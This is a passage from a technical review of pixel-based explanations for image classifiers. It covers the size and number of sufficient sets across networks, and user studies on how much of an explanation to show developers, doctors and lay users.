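The second remedy, input dropout, sets a random 20% of the pixels to zero in both training and testing. It also produced larger sufficient sets. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell a little, but accuracy on pictures with added noise, blur and other corruptions rose by about six points:

| Network | Ordinary pictures, without and with dropout | Corrupted pictures, without and with dropout |
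|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5%, 91.0% | 69.4%, 75.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2%, 94.2% | 75.1%, 80.4% |
| VGG16 | 93.7%, 91.1% | 74.1%, 80.4% |

Carter and colleagues suspect that dropout breaks up the fragile patterns behind overinterpretation. The sets may also be larger because networks trained with dropout have already seen masked pixels, which makes it harder for a search to exploit an unusual reaction to the mask. If so, some of the original tiny sets were partly artefacts of the masking.

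In a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist adversarial attacks, Carter and colleagues still found sufficient sets that made no sense to people, although they base this on examples and don't compare the sets' sizes. Adversarial training also failed to remove simplicity bias in Shah and colleagues' experiments.

A more direct approach is to stop the first cue from using up the training signal. *Gradient Starvation* adds a penalty on large logits to the loss, a method called spectral decoupling. The penalty keeps logits from growing without limit, so images continue to influence the weights after the network has learned the easiest cue. In one test, each digit's colour usually matched its label in training but usually contradicted it in testing. An ordinary network scored 23.7%, and the penalty raised this to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits. With the penalty, the network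 learned the digits' shape as well as their colour.

The penalty also worked for telling blond from dark hair in photographs of faces. Blond men made up less than 1% of the training pictures. Accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. For the digits, the researchers tuned the penalty with access to the test conditions, which a developer wouldn't normally have. They measured accuracy, not explanation size, so whether the penalty enlarges sufficient sets is still untested.

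To make networks learn more cues, Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained them in successive rounds designed so that later networks would learn what earlier ones had missed. On images that combined a digit with a CIFAR photograph, the later networks contained substantially more information about the photograph. But in a separate test on unfamiliar data, ensembles built this way did no better than ensembles whose networks differed only in their random initialization.

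## Using size to compare classifiers and flag errors

Two classifiers with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of the same photograph to classify it. A developer might hope to use this difference to choose between them, or to spot images that a classifier has probably got wrong. Kelly and colleagues tested both ideas on 15 networks.

### Fifteen networks, one search

They took three networks from each of five families. Inception and ResNet are older convolutional designs, and ConvNeXt is a ResNet modernised to resemble a vision transformer. ViT is the standard vision transformer, and EVA is a version built to scale to a billion parameters or more. The 1,000 photographs came from ImageNet, half from the validation set, which has public labels, and half from the test set, which doesn't. ReX searched every photograph with the same settings.

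The table gives the average sufficient set as a percentage of the image for the 500 labelled photographs:

| Network | All | Correct label | Wrong label | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 Huge v1 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 89.0 |
| EVA Giant | 5.4 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 89.4 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 Huge v2 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 89.4 |
| EVA-02 Large v1 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 8.2 | 89.0 |
| EVA-02 Large v2 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 | 89.4 |
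| ConvNeXt-V2 Large | 8.1 | 7.5 | 12.2 | 88.0 |
| ViT Large | 9.9 | 9.8 | 11.1 | 90.0 |
| ViT Huge v2 | 10.3 | 10.2 | 11.3 | 87.2 |
| ResNet152-D | 13.4 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 82.8 |
| ResNet152-B A1 | 14.2 | 13.7 | 16.6 | 82.8 |
| ResNet152-B A2 | 14.4 | 13.6 | 18.7 | 84.2 |
| ViT Huge v1 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 17.0 | 88.2 |
| Inception V4 | 23.0 | 22.4 | 26.1 | 84.0 |
| Inception V3 | 23.9 | 23.1 | 27.1 | 80.0 |
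| Inception-ResNet V2 | 25.0 | 24.6 | 26.5 | 81.4 |

On the unlabelled photographs, every network's average was within 1.3 points of its figure here. The families differed clearly on a Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares groups by rank and doesn't assume a bell-shaped distribution (H = 1176, p < 0.001). A Friedman test, which compares results on the same images, found differences within every family except Inception (p = 0.36). When the tests were repeated on 50 photographs from another collection, Caltech-256, the families differed again, but the tests found no differences within EVA, Inception or ResNet. Fifty images may have been too few to show them.

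The sets also lay in different places. Kelly and colleagues took the most accurate network of each family and measured overlap on photographs that all five classified correctly. The average Dice score ranged from 0.14 for EVA Giant and Inception to 0.30 for ConvNeXt and ViT Large. The low score for Inception partly reflects the difference in size. EVA Giant's sets cover 5.2% of the image on average and Inception's cover 22.4%, and two sets of those sizes can't score above 0.38, even if the smaller lies entirely inside the larger. Going by the average sizes, roughly 37% of EVA Giant's pixels also belong to Inception's set and roughly 30% belong to ConvNeXt's, although the Dice score with ConvNeXt is twice as high. Randomly placed sets as large as Inception's and ConvNeXt's would contain about 22% and 6% of EVA Giant's pixels, so EVA Giant and ConvNeXt agree much more than chance would predict.

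The second measure of position was the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from any pixel in either set to the nearest pixel in the other. It averaged 79 pixels between ResNet and ViT, and 139 between Inception and either ConvNeXt or EVA. One stray pixel can determine this distance, so outliers exaggerate the separation between the sets.

Because ReX ran only once per network and image, some of the disagreement could come from the search choosing among several sufficient sets. Trędowicz and colleagues found that SEAMS masks from different runs on the small vision transformer shared 62% of their combined area, while masks for that transformer and a ConvNeXt of about the same size shared only 13%. At least for SEAMS, the network affects the chosen pixels much more than the random start does.

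### Overfitting or tolerance of masks

Kelly and colleagues conclude that larger networks tend to need smaller sets, and suggest that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting. Overfitting normally means that a network does well on its training images and worse on new ones. The table offers little support for that suggestion, since the networks with the smallest sets are among the most accurate on the validation photographs. Across all 15 networks, the rank correlation between average set size and accuracy is about −0.8. Overinterpretation describes the concern better because it can coexist with high test accuracy, as Carter and colleagues point out.

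The link with network size is also uncertain. ViT Huge v1 needed more of the image than ViT Large. Kelly and Chockler used the same tool and also replaced masked pixels with zeros. They found that three much smaller networks needed an average of 4% of the image, and their ResNet50, with about 25 million parameters, needed less than their MobileNet. The larger ResNet-152 needs about 14% in the table. The two studies used differently trained weights, which may affect explanation size more than the number of parameters does.

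Kelly and colleagues raise another possible explanation, that some networks cope better with masked images. Missingness bias can enlarge a network's sufficient sets, and networks vary widely in how well they tolerate masks. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) cites an experiment that removed a random half of each image. DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, kept 70% accuracy, while a ResNet50 fell to 0.1%.

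ConvNeXt-V2 and EVA both learned to reconstruct hidden parts of pictures before they learned labels, which is further evidence that they tolerate missing content. Tolerance therefore seems the more likely reason for much of the gap, although a tolerant network can still depend on a narrow cue. One could test this by training an Inception network further on randomly masked photographs. If its sets shrank from 24% to about 5% while its accuracy on whole photographs stayed the same, tolerance would explain most of the original gap.

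### Larger or smaller sets for wrong labels

All 15 networks had larger average sets when they were wrong, by between 1.1 and 5.1 percentage points. The gap for ConvNeXt-V2 Large, 12.2% against 7.5%, was one of the widest. In a mixed linear model that accounted for the networks' different accuracies, the effect was 2.6 points, with a standard error of 0.4. On Caltech-256, it was 3.3 points.

Carter and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10. At every confidence threshold, their three networks had smaller sets for images they misclassified, both on the original images and on copies corrupted by noise, blur and other distortions. The researchers were surprised because the networks were also less confident when they were wrong. With lower confidence, fewer pixels should be removable before the output drops below the threshold, leaving a larger set.

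The studies differ in several ways:

| | Carter and colleagues | Kelly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 32 by 32 pixels, 10 classes | ImageNet photographs, 1,000 classes |
| Networks | Three, with up to 14.7 million parameters | Fifteen, with up to about a billion |
| Requirement | A fixed confidence | The same top label, at any confidence |
| Wrong labels included | Those at or above the threshold | All |
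| Replacement value | Dataset mean | Zero after preprocessing |
| Search | Removes single pixels (SIS) | Restores pixels in order of responsibility (ReX) |

The replacement value is the least likely cause, because zero after preprocessing is usually the dataset mean or a similar grey.

The choice of requirement alone could reverse the result. Suppose that the label of a correctly labelled picture ranks first after 5 pixels and reaches 99% after 25, while the label of a mislabelled picture does so after 8 and 20. The wrong label then has the larger set if the label only has to rank first, but the smaller set if it has to reach 99%.

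It also matters which mistakes are counted. At their 99% threshold, Carter and colleagues counted only mistakes the network made with at least 99% confidence. Such a mistake may come from one strong, misleading cue, which would fit in a small set. Lower-confidence mistakes, which Kelly and colleagues include, probably have weaker evidence spread over more of the picture. But this difference is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Carter and colleagues found the same pattern at their lower thresholds.

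The search may add to the gap because ReX's sets, unlike those of SIS, can contain useless pixels when the ranking is poor. The ranking may be poor in a cluttered photograph with evidence for several labels.

Errors on ImageNet are also harder to interpret, because a prediction can differ from the label and still be reasonable. For one photograph labelled "home theater", EVA predicted that label and two ConvNeXt networks predicted "television". The set for one of those ConvNeXt networks was very similar to EVA's. Set size also varies between classes. In Carter and colleagues' ImageNet results, the average ranged from 1.1% for bearskins to 40% for English foxhounds, with whippets at 27%. If networks make more mistakes on similar dog breeds, and those breeds have large sets, incorrect predictions will have larger sets on average even if correct and incorrect predictions have similar set sizes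 within each breed. Neither paper reports a comparison within classes.

The easiest way to investigate the conflict would be to start with the CIFAR-10 networks. The order in which SIS removes pixels doesn't depend on the threshold, so researchers could keep that order and change only the stopping rule, restoring pixels until the original label ranks first. They would include every misclassified image and compare each with a correctly classified image that has the same predicted class and similar confidence. If the misclassified images now had larger sets, either the stopping rule or the choice of mistakes would explain the conflict, and repeating the comparison on only the confident mistakes would show which. If they still had smaller sets, researchers could run ReX on the same images and networks. Larger explanations for the misclassified images would then suggest that the search method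 caused the conflict. Otherwise, the remaining explanations would be differences in the datasets and networks.

### Size as an error flag

Kelly and colleagues suggest comparing each new image's set size with the sizes for the same classifier's earlier correct and incorrect labels. They warn that the effect is small and may have limited practical use. For example, if sizes in both groups followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a gap of 2.6 points between their averages would mean that a random mistake had a larger set than a random correct answer only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

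Checking confidence takes less computation than measuring explanation size, because it requires only one run of the classifier. Mistakes tend to have lower confidence, and uncertain labels may take more pixels to keep. Explanation size could therefore give the same warning as confidence. To find out, a developer would have to compare images of similar confidence. The developer would also need labelled images from the intended use to learn whether large or small pixel sets indicate errors there.

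The set's content may reveal more than its size. The most accurate network of each family misclassified a photograph of a grey fox as a hyena. Their sets all lay around the centre and rear of the body, and none included the black-striped, black-tipped tail that a person would use to recognise the fox.

### Counting the sets

The number of separate sufficient sets is much more strongly related to accuracy. Kawano and colleagues call these sets Minimal Sufficient Views and found six of them in a photograph of a cat.

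They counted the views for all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs with a ResNet-101:

| Views | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 53.8 | 80.8 | 86.5 | 89.1 | 90.5 | 91.9 | 93.7 |

When the network had only one view, its label was wrong almost half the time. Among photographs it labelled "pizza", those with more than five views included typical pizzas with tomato sauce and toppings, while those with one view included pizzas with neither and some things that weren't pizza. Counting views doesn't require the true labels, so the count could flag doubtful images when the network is in use. But the table doesn't show how much information the count adds to the confidence of each prediction.

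Kawano and colleagues tested the average number of views against average confidence as a way to compare networks. Confidence tracked accuracy well among most of the convolutional networks, but the relation weakened when transformers were included. The number of views kept its rank correlation of 0.93 with accuracy across both kinds of network. On 75 distorted versions of ImageNet, with one ResNet and one vision transformer, the correlation was 0.92. The counts were also similar on training and validation images, whereas networks were noticeably more confident on their training images. A developer could therefore use the counts to compare networks without setting aside new images.

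The count depends on how finely the software divides the image. With four regions per step, it finds fewer views and takes about half a second per photograph, compared with 42 seconds for 32 regions. The correlation with accuracy stayed high at every setting, but counts from different settings aren't comparable. The results with different fills in *Minimal Sufficient Views*, mentioned earlier, come from a later version of this paper.

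The size of separate sets limits how many there can be, because they all have to fit into one image. If each covers a quarter of the image, there can be at most four. Larger sets for wrong labels on ImageNet would therefore be consistent with the low accuracy at one view, although Kawano and colleagues didn't compare the sizes.

### Several parts together, or any one of several

Two classifiers can also have the same number of sets, of the same size, but respond differently when part of a set is removed. Jiang and colleagues call a classifier compositional if it builds its confidence from several parts jointly, so that losing one part lowers the confidence only a little. They call it disjunctive if any of several different combinations of a few parts is enough for high confidence. In the toy classifier, A and B have a disjunctive relation, since either alone adds the full 0.6. If each added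 0.3 instead, the relation would be compositional.

To measure this, they used the beam search of Shitole and colleagues on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with the same grid and 90% requirement and a blurred background. They then removed patches from each sufficient set one at a time and counted the smaller sets that still kept at least half the original confidence. Many such subsets indicate a compositional classifier. These are the results for six of the 13 networks:

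| Network | Sets per image | Patches per set | Subsets keeping half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, older training | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2, newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

Distillation, which here means training the transformer to imitate a convolutional network, made DeiT-S more disjunctive, with more and smaller sets of patches and far fewer subsets. Part of the drop in subsets comes simply from the smaller set sizes, since a set of eight patches has 254 smaller non-empty subsets and a set of six has only 62. A few photographs with very large sets can therefore dominate the average.

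Jiang and colleagues' most interesting result comes from a ConvNeXt with small filters, which they trained with layer normalisation and with batch normalisation. Both methods rescale a network's internal signals to a standard range, but layer normalisation does this across all the channels (feature maps) of an image, while batch normalisation treats each channel separately. Replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation left the number of sets at 9.3 and their size at 6.5 or 6.6 patches, but cut the number of subsets from 3,090 to 673. Arithmetic can't explain this drop, and comparing explanation sizes would not have revealed it. They suggest that a few strong channels dominate the prediction under batch normalisation, and their measurements of channel activity show such a pattern.

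Jiang and colleagues say they lack the evidence to settle which behaviour is better, but they suspect that compositional networks may be harder to fool and better at expressing partial confidence.

Across the 13 networks in their data, accuracy has a rank correlation of about 0.56 with the number of sets and −0.25 with set size. This agrees with Kawano and colleagues' emphasis on number, though 13 networks are too few to be sure. The correlation with size is also much weaker than the −0.8 in the ReX comparison, which used different networks, a different fill and a different requirement.

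### What a difference in size supports

Suppose one classifier needs 5% of the image and another needs 14%, with the same photographs, search, replacement value and requirement. The developer can conclude that the first keeps its label with less of the image visible when that value replaces the rest. The comparison doesn't show that the first uses less of a whole photograph, or that it is less safe.

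The first check is to repeat the comparison with another replacement value, because the order of two classifiers can reverse. Jiang and colleagues measured four networks with both blur and grey, in patches per set:

| Network | Blur | Grey |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 7.28 | 7.65 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 6.14 | 6.98 |
| Swin-T | 8.01 | 6.99 |
| LeViT-256 (distilled transformer) | 5.50 | 6.33 |

Swin-T needs more patches than ResNet50 with blur and fewer with grey. The gap between Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T nearly disappears. The developer should also measure both classifiers' accuracy on randomly masked photographs. If the classifier with the smaller sets is also much more accurate on these, its tolerance of masks may explain why its sets are smaller.

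A ranking of classifiers by explanation size may reflect their designs or just one training run. Across three runs with different random seeds, the average set size had a standard deviation of 0.74 patches for DeiT-S, or about 9% of the average, but only 0.07 for Swin-T. A small difference between two networks may therefore disappear after retraining.

A developer who wants to know how much of the whole photograph affects the label also needs complete sets, which can rank the classifiers differently. In Kelly and Chockler's comparison, Swin_t needed far fewer pixels than MobileNet to keep its label, but slightly more for a complete set. A developer who worries that the 5% classifier depends on a narrow cue can test this directly by masking that 5% in the original photographs and measuring how often the label changes.

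## How much of the explanation to show people

A developer can mask that 5%, change the replacement value and run the search again, but a radiologist or customer who receives the finished explanation usually can't. They see a label with one map or region beside it, and the display's designer has already decided what to leave out.

### Four outcomes

What a designer can safely leave out depends on what the explanation is supposed to achieve. User studies measure at least four outcomes:

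- understanding: the reader can predict what the classifier will do, for example when something covers part of the picture;
- task performance: the reader does their own job better, such as finding a fracture on an X-ray;
- stated trust: the reader says that they trust the classifier or its explanation;
- warranted reliance: the reader follows the classifier when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong.

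*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) makes a similar division and cites a survey in which the results for trust, usability, understanding and performance were often inconsistent.

Stated trust and warranted reliance are the easiest to confuse. Suppose a classifier answers a yes-or-no question about 100 X-rays and gets 80 right. A doctor sees its answers first without a map and then, on a similar set of X-rays, with one. In this invented example, the results are:

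| | Without a map | With a map |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| All answers accepted | 78 | 90 |
| Correct decisions by the doctor | 82 | 82 |

With a map, the doctor agrees with the classifier more often and would probably report trusting it more. But the number of correct decisions stays at 82, because the doctor accepts six more right answers and six more wrong ones.

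### The case for showing more

Some of the best evidence for fuller explanations comes from a study of music recommendations. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) gave 17 people without a computing background up to eight songs each, with explanations on paper. After every song, a researcher asked the participant why the system had chosen it. The system picked artists by finding listeners with similar taste, then songs by a vote among 100 decision trees.

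The researchers varied two properties of the explanations. Completeness meant how much of the system an explanation describes, which is completeness for the user. Soundness meant how truthfully each part describes the system, which is different from soundness in the proof sense. They tested four combinations:

| Soundness and completeness | Reason given for each song | Similar listeners shown | Certainty shown | Overview of the process |
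|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | A sample of the real trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Both medium | One simpler tree | 10 | Yes | No |
| High soundness, low completeness | A sample of the real trees | 5 | No | No |
| Low soundness, high completeness | A rule with a single feature | 15 | Yes | Yes |

The researchers scored understanding by subtracting the number of incorrect statements each person made about the system from the number of correct ones, then converting the result to a 0-to-10 scale. Three of the four best scores came from people whose explanations were high on both properties. The researchers had expected this version to overwhelm people and the medium one to work best, but most people with the medium version scored near the bottom. People with truthful but incomplete explanations also had some of the worst scores.

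Trust followed a different pattern. The three lowest trust scores came from people with the single-feature rule, even though their explanations covered the whole system. One of them couldn't understand why the explanation kept coming back to loudness. The scores measured trust in the explanations, not the recommendations, based on whether people believed the explanations were accurate and included everything important.

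Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more than soundness. They advise designers to simplify the reasons but keep the coverage when users find full explanations too much work. Only four or five people used each version, so the comparison is weak evidence. The advice also looks risky for images, because a simplified reason can be false and the version that followed the advice produced the lowest trust.

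In this study, two explanations can cover the same pixels and differ in completeness. For the toy classifier, a display could highlight regions A and B together, or it could show them as two separate sets, each labelled as sufficient on its own. Only the second display shows that the classifier needs just one of them. Adding pixels may also make an explanation less informative. The complete set for Kelly and Chockler's washbasin covered 82% of the photograph, and a reader who sees that much of it highlighted learns little about which parts mattered.

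A single small sufficient set is closest to the truthful but incomplete explanation in the music study. The classifier gives the same label from those pixels alone, so the explanation is true, but it omits other sets that would also work.

#### Several small sets instead of one heatmap

Shitole and colleagues tested a way to show those other sets. Their structured attention graph begins with three different sufficient sets from their beam search. Under each set, it shows what is left after removing one patch and the classifier's new confidence. It keeps removing patches until the confidence falls below 40%.

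Sixty engineering students were randomly assigned to see either the graph or a heatmap from Grad-CAM or I-GOS. For each of ten photographs, they saw two versions with different parts covered and chose the one they thought would get higher confidence for the original label. They answered once without the explanation and once with it. When they had the explanation, students averaged 8.6 correct answers out of 10 using the graph, 5.4 using I-GOS and 5.3 using Grad-CAM, while guessing would give 5.

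In the toy classifier, covering A in the image leaves the score at 1.0, while covering C lowers it to 0.7. The Integrated Gradients heatmap would mislead a reader into expecting that covering A lowers the score more, because it assigns 0.6 to A and 0.3 to C. A reader who knows that B is also a sufficient set has a good chance of predicting correctly.

The graph also helped students judge their own answers. They were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, whereas students with heatmaps were about equally confident in both cases. But the graph took longer to read.

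The students could click on either option to highlight the related parts of the graph. To find out how much each part of this design helped, the researchers gave 40 more students one of two reduced versions. Half saw the graph but couldn't click, and half could click but saw only the sufficient sets, without the smaller sets beneath them. Both groups scored significantly lower than students with the full version, though the group that couldn't click still scored higher than students with either heatmap. Showing several sufficient sets therefore helps less than also showing what happens when part of a set is removed.

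The test suited the graph unusually well because the questions were about covered photographs. The graph lists the classifier's confidence for such photographs, so students could partly look up the answers. Developers often have this kind of question when debugging a classifier, but the study didn't test whether the graph helps people decide when to accept a label.

### The case for showing less

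People rarely give every cause when they explain something to each other. *Minimalistic Explanations* (Schuessler and Weiß, 2019) cites Tim Miller's review of social science research in arguing that explanations have to be selective, because a full account of a complex model is often impossible to give or understand.

Long explanations also take effort. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes a 2018 experiment by Narayanan and colleagues with 100 participants. Larger explanations, repeated variables and more separate ideas made people slower and less satisfied. Those explanations were written rules, so the results may not apply to heatmaps, which people can take in at a glance.

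Some people barely read explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made yes-or-no decisions with an AI's suggestion and an explanation in the form of a highlighted table, a bar chart or text. They often spent very little time on the explanation, and some clearly didn't look at it in detail, so a more complete one would not have helped them.

Extra items can also be less useful than the first. *LLEXICORP* (2025) evaluated a system that explains a label through several ranked concepts and highlights where each one appears. Participants found the concepts ranked second to fifth considerably less useful than the first, and the paper warns that such concepts may clutter the explanation. Part of the problem was the highlighting, which participants agreed marked the right place in only 61% of responses. When people accepted both the concept and its location,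 89% found the explanation useful, so better highlighting might make some of the lower-ranked concepts worth showing.

Papers often claim, without testing it on people, that sparse maps are easier to understand. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) defines sparsity as a map's highest value divided by its average and links high sparsity to trust and easier comprehension. A single very bright pixel would raise this ratio without making the map any clearer.

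These findings support giving short explanations to people with little time or interest. They don't show that a short explanation helps people understand the classifier better. In the music and attention graph studies, people who received more of the right information understood the system better.

### Recognising an object from a small region

To test whether a small region makes sense to people, one can hide the rest of the image and ask them what the region shows. Schuessler and Weiß photographed seven everyday objects and prepared two explanations for each. For one, volunteers marked the regions they considered most relevant, and for the other, LIME selected regions using an Inception v3 network. The researchers showed each participant one explanation per object, as paper cutouts of the regions.

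Twenty people took part, and 15 returned the questionnaire. They identified the object in 59 of 78 answers (75.64%) when the region explained a correct label and in 5 of 27 (18.52%) when it explained a wrong one. These figures combine regions chosen by people with regions chosen by LIME, so they don't measure how well people can read LIME's explanations alone. The study also didn't vary the size of the regions.

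The participants then saw the original photographs and rated how far they would trust a classifier that gave these explanations. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.89 for correct labels and 2.17 for wrong ones. The researchers had marked which labels were wrong, so this difference doesn't show that the regions exposed the mistakes. Trust averaged 3.83 for human-made regions and 2.99 for LIME regions, a difference of 28%. The abstract reports 79% higher trust in human-made explanations, but that figure matches the gap between correct and wrong labels.

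*Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* (Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2021) came closer to varying size alone. About 3,200 online workers played a guessing game. Each worker first saw the 5% of pixels that an attribution method ranked highest and tried to choose the right name for the animal or food from a short list. After a wrong answer or "I don't know", the worker saw more pixels, in order of rank. The researchers measured how often people answered correctly at each size.

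Of the four methods tested on a ResNet50, Grad-CAM let people recognise objects from the smallest share of the picture, probably because its broad, connected patches preserve small shapes better than scattered pixels do. None of the four automated tests ranked the methods in the same order as people did.

The game measures whether people recognise the object, which is different from understanding the classifier. Someone may recognise a cat from its ear without knowing whether the classifier would still label the image "cat" if the ear were hidden. The game also favours methods that reveal the object, even if the classifier relied on the background.

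How much people need to see also depends on the kind of picture. Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, asked people to classify image segments and recorded their speed and errors. Segments from Grad-CAM were easy to interpret for indoor scenes and landscapes but not for single objects. Segments from XRAI, which highlights connected regions, showed the opposite pattern. When a ResNet classified the same segments, each method largely worked for the same kinds of picture as it did with people.

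Müller and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment in which people ranked the pieces of a scene by relevance, putting the main object first and neglecting its surroundings. Other people then needed to see more pieces to name the scene than when a method that explains a neural network had ranked them. A designer who crops an explanation to the obvious object may therefore remove context that people need to understand it.

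An explanation can also describe the shape of a region in words. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) divides a picture into connected shapes, calculates a Shapley value for each and describes the result in phrases such as "a large elongated structure". In its user study, people found these explanations easy to use and preferred them to standard ones, but this doesn't show that they could predict the classifier's output any better.

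### Ratings of sparse and diffuse maps

Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate maps from their three kinds of network. Each student saw plain gradient maps for ten clothing pictures and ten CIFAR-10 pictures, without knowing which network had produced them. On a five-point scale, they rated whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. At the end, they compared the maps side by side and chose the most comprehensible one:

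| Training of the network | Enough information | Trust | Chosen as most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

The sparser maps in the second row scored about a point higher than the diffuse ones in the first. Sparsity can't explain the further preference for smoothed maps, whose Gini indices were almost the same as those in the second row. Students described the diffuse maps as "too noisy" and the sparse, unsmoothed ones as "sharper but incomplete". They seemed to want less clutter but enough of the object's structure to make sense of what remained. Smoothing raised trust by only 0.06 points, which is too little to matter in practice.

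The networks with higher trust ratings made about twice as many mistakes on ordinary pictures, and the students couldn't have known this from the maps. A designer who chose a network by its trust rating would have picked one of the less accurate ones.

#### Better predictions with no more trust

Kares and colleagues measured trust and understanding in the same study. Their 166 participants were graduates in information or communication technology, and each used Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, they saw three photographs with maps. They then estimated the network's accuracy for that class and predicted which of six other photographs it would classify correctly.

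| Method | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions for single photographs | Trust in the classifier (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% | 3.22 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% | 3.19 |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% | 3.27 |

Participants estimated accuracy best with Grad-CAM, which had the most diffuse maps of the three methods. Its advantage was small, and for single photographs, only the advantage over LIME was statistically significant. Trust and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the groups, so questionnaires alone would not have revealed the advantage. Since every participant worked with a map, the study can't show whether any of the maps helped.

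The methods also differ in colour, shape and resolution, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity. Comparing maps from the same method removes some of these differences. If we read the sparseness measure as a Gini index, sparser maps were associated with better accuracy estimates for Guided Backpropagation and LIME. For Guided Backpropagation, a 0.1 higher Gini index was associated with an error about 4.6 points smaller. For Grad-CAM, by contrast, more diffuse maps, as measured by entropy, were associated with better estimates.

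If these patterns are real, no single level of sparsity is best for every method. A map of fine edges may benefit from fewer edges, while a broad patch may need to cover enough of the object. But each analysis uses only 12 classes, and accuracy may simply have been easier to guess for some classes with sparser maps.

### When a convincing map supports a wrong answer

Studies of sparse and diffuse maps rarely measure whether people follow the classifier at the right times. Müller's review of 68 studies covers people's performance with saliency maps more broadly. Of the 47 studies that compared using saliency maps with having no explanation, in at least one condition or measure, 55% found that the maps improved performance, 30% found that they worsened it and 70% found no effect. A study could count in more than one group, so these figures don't show how large or consistent the effects were.

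Attribution maps helped most consistently when people had to find out whether a classifier relied on the wrong features. They rarely helped people classify images themselves, and when they did, the classifier was usually right. In several studies, maps made people agree with the classifier more often without making them more accurate. In one, people became more likely to accept the classifier's uncertain answers and less likely to accept its confident ones.

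A clear map can make people more likely to accept the AI's errors. Müller describes a study in which well-placed, understandable maps led people to agree with the AI whether or not it was right. In another, people repeated more of the AI's errors with the explanations that were easiest to use, so those explanations may also have been the most persuasive. A small, tidy region on the relevant part of an X-ray could have the same effect. It shows that the classifier used a sensible part of the image, but readers may take it as a sign that the conclusion is correct.

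In one medical imaging study in the review, maps improved diagnosis when disease was present but led doctors to find disease in healthy patients. Many methods always highlight something, even when the answer is "no disease", and a doctor may mistake the bright area for a finding. Chockler and Halpern's tumour example shows that explaining an absence may require evidence from many parts of the image, so a small highlighted region explains an absence poorly.

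How much a map highlights can directly affect how well people perform. When experienced chess players used maps to choose their moves, one method helped them, while two others made them play worse by highlighting too few squares or too many. This is one of the few results linking too small an explanation to worse decisions, although the methods also differed in which squares they highlighted. According to Müller, players also tended to overlook important features that the maps missed.

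### Choosing by purpose

#### Debugging

A developer looking for faults should see several sufficient sets, each shown separately and labelled with the classifier's confidence, along with what happens when that set is masked in the original photograph. The display should also include evidence against the label, since hiding it can make a decision look more certain than it is.

The extra reading time is easier to justify here than in other settings. But Müller reports that professional developers sometimes stopped searching after a few examples seemed to confirm a problem. The tool should therefore include randomly chosen photographs as well as the most striking ones, along with a summary of patterns across the dataset. In every study that compared the two, maps with examples of what the network had detected in the highlighted area helped more than maps alone.

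#### Expert review

A doctor needs to see the whole image, because the classifier may have missed something outside the highlighted area. An outline that can be switched off is therefore safer than a mask that hides the rest of the image. People also seem to prefer outlines. In *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026), a study of questions about documents, participants preferred a rectangle around the answer to a dark overlay on everything else.

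Experts may also need more detail than novices. In a study of bone fractures that Müller describes, experienced radiologists benefited from fine maps rather than coarse ones. The colours mattered more for less experienced radiologists, who did better with an ordinary heatmap than with one that used red and blue for "fracture" and "no fracture". *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) found that the drawing style also affected people's judgments of whether a map matched an object.

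Before using a display, a hospital should test it on both cases the classifier gets right and cases it gets wrong. It should count how often doctors accept each kind of answer and how often their final diagnosis is correct. If a map mainly raises acceptance of wrong answers, it is better to leave it out, even if doctors say they like it. For a negative result, the display could list the areas the classifier checked, provided that tests confirm it uses them.

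#### Lay users

Someone who wants to know why a photo app chose a label probably needs to see only one connected region, outlined on the full photograph. A caption such as "This part alone is enough for the label, but other parts may be enough too" discourages the reader from assuming that the classifier ignored everything else, without enlarging the region. Designers should include this caption only if the classifier still chooses the label when shown that region alone.

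Further sets and an overview of the process can go behind a link, which keeps the first view short. In the music study, people seldom consulted the overview, but half of those who referred to it correctly described the process of choosing artists or songs, a larger share than for any other explanation. Kulesza and colleagues suggest letting people open such material from a concrete example.

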